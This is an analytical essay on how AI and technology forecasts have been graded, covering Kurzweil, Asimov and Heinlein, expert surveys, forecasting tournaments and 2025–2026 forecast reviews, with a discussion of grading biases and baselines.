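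Graders need to interpret vague words in a way that a reader could have at the time of the prediction. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) reproduces Stuart Armstrong's instructions to volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions. They had to ask how someone in 1999 would have imagined a future in which people "routinely" used a device. They also had to avoid giving predictions the benefit of the doubt, because people can find meanings in hindsight that nobody could have used beforehand. For example, "Two mighty towers will fall" now sounds like a prediction of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but before the attacks it could have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

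The test should also specify whether a prediction's stated cause has to be right. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up data online, but he reasoned that backups would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Larger portable disks already existed, and Luu thinks online backup caught on because it was more convenient. Luu gave the futurists credit in such cases, and says a strict reading would have lowered their scores. Kurzweil's predictions of remote teaching for 2019 raised a similar problem, because the pandemic made much of it happen a year later. Armstrong told his graders to ignore the pandemic and judge the predictions by conditions in 2019, according to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020).

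### Comparing graders

Armstrong's volunteers knew they were grading Kurzweil's predictions. Armstrong had found them mainly on Less Wrong, a forum where many people already had opinions about Kurzweil's work, and some commenters thought this would make the volunteers too harsh. Removing Kurzweil's name would not have helped much, since his predictions are easy to recognise, but mixing them with other people's predictions might have.

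Graders who agree on most entries may still be doing little better than guessing. Suppose two people each mark 90% of a list wrong, choosing at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of it. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 90% of the list, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

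Some disagreements disappear once the graders read the surrounding text. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Arb Research marked this wrong. One of Karnofsky's readers objected that Sputnik flew eight years after the prediction. The person who collected the data replied that the passage describes an old woman retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. The reader then found a copy of the book and agreed that the context favoured this interpretation.

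The same reader did get another grade changed. Arb had given Heinlein a hit for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. After the reader complained, Arb's data collector changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was a plain miss.

### What happens to ambiguous entries

Arb put ambiguous predictions and near misses in one category, which Karnofsky left out of his hit rates. Of Asimov's predictions about technology, 11 are marked right, 4 are marked wrong, and 8 are in that category.

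| Treatment of the 8 entries | Hits | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as right | 19 | 23 | 83% |
| Leave out | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Give half credit | 15 | 23 | 65% |
| Count as wrong | 11 | 23 | 48% |

Leaving out the undecided entries gives the same result as assuming that 73% of them were right. This is generous, because a near miss is a prediction that failed. With c right, w wrong and u undecided entries, the hit rate can be anywhere from c / (c + w + u) to (c + u) / (c + w + u). Publishing all three counts lets readers work out this range. Separating near misses from entries that nobody can decide would also help.

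### Kurzweil, from 86% to 7%

The 86% figure comes from Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions. Peter Diamandis repeated it in an article, writing that 115 of 147 predictions had proved correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%. Diamandis was hardly a neutral judge, since he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

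Diamandis cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article came out, and only 4 of 59 predictions passed. Luu and Kurzweil differed in strictness, but they also graded different sets of predictions. Kurzweil's count of 147 was circulating by January 2013, before any prediction about 2019 was due, and more than half of the entries on the Wikipedia list concern 2019. Still, only about twenty of the entries Luu graded have earlier dates. Even if all four hits were among those, the rate would be only about 20%, so strictness probably explains most of the gap between Kurzweil's results and Luu's.

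Luu marked a prediction wrong if any part of it was wrong. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized computers came true, so Luu marked the prediction wrong. Luu gave the same mark to the prediction that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, although the half about neural nets was right. One of Armstrong's commenters considered that half impressive because people in 1999 would have dismissed it.

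*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Grading statements separately can greatly change the share marked right. If 42% of statements are right and each prediction combines three independent statements, only 0.42³, or 7%, of the predictions are right in every part. Real statements aren't independent, but the example shows that two graders could agree about every fact and still report 42% and 7%.

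Splitting a prediction into separate statements also creates some that are easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appears as two statements in Armstrong's list. One grader marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction scored 50%.

Eighteen people volunteered for the 2009 grading and nine took part. They made 531 assessments, about three per statement, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Armstrong accepted any prediction that had come true by 2011, two years late. Of the assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". One volunteer graded all 172 statements and another only 10, but giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference to the results.

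A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia graded more harshly, with 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong had not told them to judge each statement independently, so some may have marked a statement false because the one before it was wrong. They could also choose which statements to grade, and anyone giving a second grade could see the first.

For the 2019 predictions, 34 people graded 105 statements, and most of them graded all 105. About 24% of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true", and about 67% were "false" or "weakly false".

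| Graded by | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, mostly about 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil did worse over twenty years than over ten, but the 2019 grading also had no two-year grace period. The new graders agreed fairly well. The standard deviation of their grades for each statement averaged 0.97, where 0 means that everyone agreed and 2 means that half said "true" and half said "false". They were unanimous about five statements, all about virtual reality or similar technology, and marked all five false. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue" in 2019, probably because they pictured different students.

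Luu objects to adding up the grades this way because 12% of grades being "true" does not mean that 12% of the predictions were true. He averaged the grades for each statement instead. Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", and 32 rounded to "false". He is right about what the 12% means, but a few dissenting grades can keep an average from rounding to "true". If 28 of 34 graders say "true" and 6 say "false", the average is 1.7, which rounds to "weakly true". It would be clearer to report how many statements a majority considered at least weakly true.

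### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright graded them in 2002. Eight experts independently gave each forecast a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
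| 1 | "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | "Okay": a good prediction that came true |
| 3 | "Not Yet": might still happen |
| 4 | "Oops": wrong |
| 5 | "What?": what were they thinking? |

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation lasting months or years.

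The scale mixes how accurate a forecast was with how impressive it was, which can distort the result. If four experts say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2, and the forecast counts as accurate even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser doubts that combining the scores differently would change the overall results much. The experts disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

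Kahn and Wiener also gave some indication of how confident they were, estimating that they agreed with about 90% to 95% of the forecasts. This could mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought at least 90 of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so an innovation on the more likely list should have had a probability above 83%.

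On that reading, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 of their predictions to come true, and about 45 did. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he distinguishes this from being unable to make interesting predictions that often come true. The distinction is sound, but a grader can apply it only if forecasters say how confident they are. Muehlhauser found that they seldom did, or that they used words such as "likely", which people take to mean very different probabilities.

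### What a hit rate of 50% is worth

Suppose two forecasters each make 100 predictions and get 50 right. Well-informed people at the time gave each of the first forecaster's predictions a 10% chance and each of the second's a 90% chance. Those odds imply about 10 correct predictions for the first forecaster and 90 for the second, so the first did far better than this baseline and the second did far worse.

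Random guessing also provides a simple baseline for multiple-choice questions. Muehlhauser explains that a random guesser gets half of two-way questions right and a third of three-way questions. Predictions in books have no fixed set of answers to guess from. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" on the grounds that even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression.

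A sceptic who denied all of Kurzweil's statements would have scored 46% for 2009, compared with Kurzweil's 42%, and 67% for 2019, compared with his 24%. This baseline unfairly favours the sceptic, because the more detail a claim contains, the easier it is to deny. Thinking of a specific possibility that later happens is also harder than rejecting someone else's.

Armstrong's readers suggested fairer comparisons. One remembered marking in the margins of Kurzweil's book, when it came out, which predictions seemed right. Those notes would show what at least one reader thought at the time. Another proposed using the 1998 predictions of Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future by "remote viewing", as a control group. McMoneagle predicted that the average computer would have 128 megabytes of memory in 2008 and that most cancers would have a cure by then. If he scored as well as Kurzweil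 on claims of similar difficulty, Kurzweil's method would deserve little credit.

Luu argues that Kurzweil shouldn't get extra credit for boldness, because the predictions he got right were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants. If a forecaster makes 40 safe predictions and 22 bold ones, and only 7 come true, all of them safe, they deserve no credit for the bold ones. Reporting separate hit rates for safe and bold predictions would show this, if graders can tell which were bold.

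### Did the futurists do acceptably?

Karnofsky called the record of the three science fiction writers "fine" because he only wanted to show that forecasts of AI powerful enough to transform society deserve attention. He thinks they would deserve it even if we couldn't tell whether they were as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. He also expects them to be better than the writers' casual guesses, because they draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours.

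Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly rounds up in the futurists' favour. His first complaint is that Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the count. Counting Arb's whole middle category as wrong would lower Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. That is an upper limit on the correction, since some of those entries are ambiguous. Luu agrees that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded himself.

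Luu also complains that many of Arb's hits are too vague to count. Arb gave Asimov credit for a prediction that would have been true whatever happened, that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Arb says that the predictions are usually very vague and that few name both a year and a measure. Luu therefore objects when Karnofsky uses these hit rates to support today's more precise AI forecasts.

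Luu also doubts that the extra effort makes the new forecasts reliable. In one report that Karnofsky relies on, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. Luu says the report's estimate of computing costs did not come from anyone with deep knowledge of computer hardware. He would trust a plain guess more, because the model obscures the uncertainty.

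A commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that the serious reports would do worse than the science fiction, because people who write reports want to look respectable. Arb's data collector replied that the science fiction writers were hugely biased towards being entertaining. Neither had evidence of how large these biases are.

Luu's criticism of the numbers is mostly right, and it shows that Karnofsky's hit rates are too high. But it doesn't refute the modest conclusion. Even with every near miss counted as wrong, Asimov got 10 of his 28 difficult predictions right. This is a respectable result for guesses about the world thirty or more years ahead, provided that the difficulty ratings, which were made with hindsight, are accurate.

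### Hindsight and the opinion of the time

Once people know what happened, they find it hard to remember how uncertain it was. The graders of the 2019 predictions gave their best average score to the statement that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Armstrong argues that this prediction, which looks trivial now, was uncertain in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes. Graders can also make the opposite mistake and give credit for predicting something that was already known. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, and a commenter pointed out that scientists had known this for a century or more.

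Search engines are affected by hindsight too, which makes it harder to find out what people said at the time. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A grader who searches for opinions on neural networks from 1999 may likewise find mostly the articles that later events made important. Asking an ordinary language model to answer as if it were 1999 is no safer, because its training data includes later events.

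Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old texts. In principle, a grader could use such a model to estimate how likely a prediction seemed at the time, and take that estimate as a baseline. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens compared modern models with their own GPT-1914, which was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. GPT-1914 matched the style of the period well, but it was small and wrote less coherently than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Prompting GPT-4o with examples of old prose did not give it a convincing period style.

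Underwood and colleagues also further trained a smaller version of GPT-4o on a few hundred old passages. For each question, experts then saw one answer from a real book and three from models, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the book's answer 56% of the time and the further trained model's answer 30% of the time. Random guessing would pick each one 25% of the time.

In an earlier test, three experts judged whether individual answers were plausible for 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.55, and often had to do extra research. Specialists in the period found it hard to judge what someone in 1914 might have written, so difficulty ratings made decades after a prediction may be unreliable too.

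In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger model trained only on texts from before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. Part of the rise may come from new names and vocabulary instead of unexpected events. A grader could reduce this problem by comparing the model's surprise at a prediction with its surprise at the opposite prediction, worded almost identically.

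Talkie is a language model with no knowledge of events after 1930. Its answers describe a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. These answers seem free of hindsight, but they don't show how many people in 1930 would have agreed with them.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested talkie and modern models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. One test measured whether a model gave real period answers a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best, but it gave the real answer the highest probability on only 44% of the questions about knowledge and reasoning. When models had to write their own answers, modern commercial models did far better. The best scored about 72 out of 100 on passages written for a particular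 period and social setting, compared with an average of 90 for real passages. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model yet estimates period probabilities well enough for research.

The available models are also trained on texts that end too early to help with AI predictions, which begin around 1950. Researchers usually choose a cutoff near 1930 because texts from before 1931 are easy to obtain, partly for copyright reasons. Judging Simon's chess prediction would require a model trained on texts up to 1957, and Kurzweil's book would require one trained on texts up to 1999.

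Even a model with the right cutoff date would learn only from what people wrote down, so its answers would reflect any publication bias. Michie's poll is a better baseline for predictions from the early 1970s.

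## Forecasts made on a fixed list of questions

Most of the work in grading old predictions goes into finding them and deciding what they meant. The organisers of a survey or tournament can avoid this work by writing their questions first, asking everyone the same ones, and keeping all the answers. The list of questions is then the denominator, and a forecast that little will change stays on record along with bolder ones. Nobody can withdraw an answer that turned out badly, so a and b both equal 1 in the formula for selective memory.

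A fixed list of questions gives a complete record only for the questions someone chose to ask and the people who agreed to answer. Graders of such lists have variously found forecasts of AI progress too fast, too slow or about right, and much of the difference comes from which questions were asked and who answered them.

### Thirty-two milestones

In the 2016 expert survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a best-selling novel. For each milestone, the survey gives the median year by which the experts thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. Scott Alexander graded the list for Asterisk in June 2023 and found that the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, was still unmet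 by the date when the experts had been 90% sure AI would have reached it.

Alexander's own table gives a slightly different count. By its dates, six milestones came early, two came in the expected year, and eight were late, including five that no AI had reached. The other 16 were still open. The early and late totals are again close, because they combine two lopsided groups. None of the ten milestones that had come due arrived early, and all six early ones had a median forecast of 2026. The experts overestimated progress in the first few years and, on those six tasks at least, underestimated it in the years that followed.

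June 2023 was also too soon for a final count. Fifteen milestones had a median date of 2026, and nine of those had not yet happened, so they could still turn out early or late. By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates will have passed. The largest error was on one of the other four, proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. The experts' median date for it was 2066, and AI systems did it about forty years earlier.

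In summer 2022 Grace repeated the survey with the same wording and mostly new respondents. By June 2023, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates. None had arrived late, but none could have, because the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024. Better evidence that the experts underestimated progress is that eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the experts' probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

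Those eight surprises had few separate causes. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, and the experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Three more of the nine had already happened when the experts answered. For example, a computer beat champion poker players in 2019, but the experts' median date for this was 2027. The ninth was the high-school history essay. Alexander also marks two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached in one of his two tables and unreached in the other.

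Alexander suspects that the experts did well in 2016 partly by luck. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical median date moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the same date and always naming the same number of years ahead. Someone who says "about six years" for any moderately hard task will look accurate if asked in 2016 but not if asked in 2022. The experts were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

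AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all the questions, so graders will be able to compare three groups of experts on the same milestones. They can first test the 2022 answers fairly at the end of 2027, when 22 of the 32 median dates will have passed.

### Opposite errors that cancel out

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money for good forecasts. Its 111 questions covered developments from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares those answers with Metaculus's combined forecasts.

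Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of possible values, so Prieto could work out the percentile at which the true value fell. If the forecasters gave a 90% chance that a test score would be lower than it turned out to be, the outcome fell at the 90th percentile. Unbiased forecasts should produce percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 69 outcomes, taken together, were consistent with this.

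The forecasts looked more one-sided within each subject. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though this could be chance. These errors roughly cancelled, so the overall result depended on how many questions of each type were on the list. If forecasts were too low on 70% of benchmark questions and 30% of all others, a list with equal numbers of both would have 50% of its forecasts too low, which looks unbiased. The figure would be 62% if four fifths of the questions were about benchmarks, and 38% if one fifth were.

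Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. One was the power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and some of which lack the type of chip AI uses. Another was the number of new papers over six months, which may depend mostly on when conference deadlines fall. Without questions like these, the tournament's forecasts would have looked more like underestimates overall.

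The forecasts were not very accurate. About 70% of them did better than treating every value in the range as equally likely, but their average score was far below the site's average for questions of the same kind. When forecasters guessed too high, they tended to be far too high. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th, although the second range should contain four times as many outcomes.

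The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI experts and superforecasters in it also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters, whom the company Hypermind had recruited, were the least accurate, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the most accurate.

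### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In this 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants spent four months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022 (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), a month before ChatGPT came out.

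The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
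| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and in every row the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the experts did. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, the experts' forecasts therefore made the combined outcome about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did. But all four probably depended on the same improvement in language models. If they amount to a single event, the factor is closer to three, about the typical gap in one row.

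In the same tournament, these forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

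Individual participants did no better than two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" does well on such questions for the same reason that "no tornado" did well for Finley. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

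The remaining 134 questions include some of the ones people most want answered. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Good results on 38 short-term questions do not show which group is right about this, and participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

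### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI later reviewed it. The 421 participants found the survey mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Most of those who worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

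| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
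| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, underestimated revenue by almost half, and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. OpenAI raised its ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The forecasters' median probability of a rise had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

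Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Adding up the published counts for the five benchmarks shows that about 81% of the ranges contained the answer, close to the intended 80%. For revenue and public concern together, only 65% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from when predicting effects on society.

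The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly an accident. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the earlier forecasters' median for the end of 2025. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 percentage points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 too high. The combined median fell between them, close to the actual score.

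The organisers may have caused part of the revenue error. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. If forecasters multiplied the starting figure to get their forecasts, the correct one would have led them to about $22 billion, and the old one explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest was unexpected growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

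### Todd's scoring in October 2026

Todd began his October 2026 review with his own forecasts, from an article he wrote in March 2025 and from his answers since August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey. He compared his panel answers with those of the experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answered the same questions. He also included *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress; a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers; and statements by company leaders.

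| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
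| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Researchers' median, about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's six-hour forecast seemed on track in October, but the others in the table were too slow, some of them enormously. Later forecasts about mathematics were still very inaccurate. In the panel's 2025 report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

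Todd's review gives an overview of what held up and does not count every forecast on the panel. He scores five of his own panel forecasts, finding three within the range he had given and two far too slow. To find out whether the rest lean the same way, someone would have to grade all the panel's questions that have come due. Grading in October 2026 also favours his conclusion, because a forecast for December that was too low could already have failed, but one that was too high could not. For example, his own median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, but nobody could mark it wrong in October. Even with these limits, a 32% forecast for a test on which AI had already scored 94% was clearly too low.

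The record also includes some correct forecasts and some that overestimated the pace of progress. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as *AI 2027* predicted. But the scenario underestimated the leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026, predicting $38 billion when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

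A fixed list of questions does not guarantee a representative set of forecasters. The AI Digest's participants correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, while most of the panel, answering months later, expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The AI Digest's participants were largely readers of a newsletter about fast AI progress, and the panel included many people who did not expect fast progress.

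### Why public statements look too optimistic

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, graded 12 predictions about 2025 from her yearly collection and got what looks like the opposite result. One was correct, one was partly correct, and the other ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten expected too much of AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own, expected too little. The correct prediction came from the critic Gary Marcus, who said that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks that year.

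Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive AI soon. The formula for selective memory shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 70% of people expected too little progress and 30% too much, but the second group was ten times as likely to state their predictions publicly. A survey of everyone would find that most people underestimated progress, but 81% of the public predictions would be overestimates.

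The two lists also cover different subjects. Several of Taylor's entries claim that AI will reach some extreme point, such as replacing half of all white-collar jobs or becoming smarter than any human, while the forecasts in Todd's table mostly concern scores and revenue. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, forecasts about test scores will tend to be too low and forecasts about jobs will tend to be too high. Revenue is an exception, because it is at least a rough measure of usefulness and grew faster than either group expected.

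Taylor and Todd also differ on how to grade predictions that come true late. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this false in the relevant sense, with a September 2025 deadline. Todd finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months usually happened in six to 18 months. That standard would give Amodei until September 2026. A strict deadline better tests what he said, but Todd's allowance is more useful for judging how much to discount the next such statement.

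Aidan McLau's entry shows the difference even more clearly. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and Taylor marked it false. AI solved one about nine months after his deadline, whereas the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected this in about 2054. A hit rate counts McLau's forecast as a miss, but it was more than 25 years closer than the median researcher's. Forecasts made at 60% should fail four times in ten, so one failure is little evidence that 60% was wrong.

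Taylor's collection can become more useful with time. In 2025 she listed 16 statements about 2026, so their outcomes could not have influenced her choice. The list still leans towards people who speak in public, but a grader who marks all 16 will at least have a complete record of it. One statement is from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI Forecast Ledger also records predictions before their outcomes are known, so outcomes can't influence its selection either, but it still includes only prominent predictions.

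### Forecasters who write their own questions

The State of AI Report has a complete, self-graded record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its writers never edit a prediction's wording, but they choose what to predict, so they can decide how hard the predictions are.

They say that most of their predictions are about events that rarely happen in a given year, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so a coin flip is the wrong baseline. This is fair, but it would be more convincing if they or someone else had written down a probability for each prediction beforehand.

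The latest set was harder to grade. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, compared with 31 hits and eight partial hits among the previous 59. A partial hit went in the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The 2025 set scores 45% if partial hits get half credit and 20% if they get none.

For predictions made up to 2024, the writers scored 75% on what AI companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Partial hits earned half credit. Each group contains between three and 16 predictions, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, a list with more questions about investment and geopolitics would probably have produced a lower total.

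We can't tell from the misses whether the writers were too optimistic about AI. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, but it has since come true. They were too early, but it would be wrong to cite the miss as proof that spending on AI was overhyped.

### How organisers choose the questions

Tournament organisers need questions that a grader can settle without argument. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that such well-defined questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. It is much easier to write one about a benchmark score in December than about whether AI has made companies better at research. Organisers may also choose questions to investigate a particular idea. The AI Digest's questions track the view that AI speeds up its own development. The Forecasting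 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of the expert panel that organisers designed around the same mechanism. This is a sensible way to study an idea, but the results are not a random sample of forecasts about AI.

Benchmarks cause a further problem because organisers prefer tests near the edge of what AI can do. There is nothing left to forecast on a test that models have mastered, and few people are interested in one on which nobody expects progress. Scores on the remaining tests are often about to enter their fastest period of improvement. Suppose the best score is 2% and doubles every six months. After two years it will be 32%, but a forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will predict 10%. Todd says he made this kind of mistake, treating a rise from 10% to 20% as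 much bigger than one from 2% to 4%. Near the top of the scale, forecasters may instead predict too much progress, because the last few problems may be the hardest. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting percentage.

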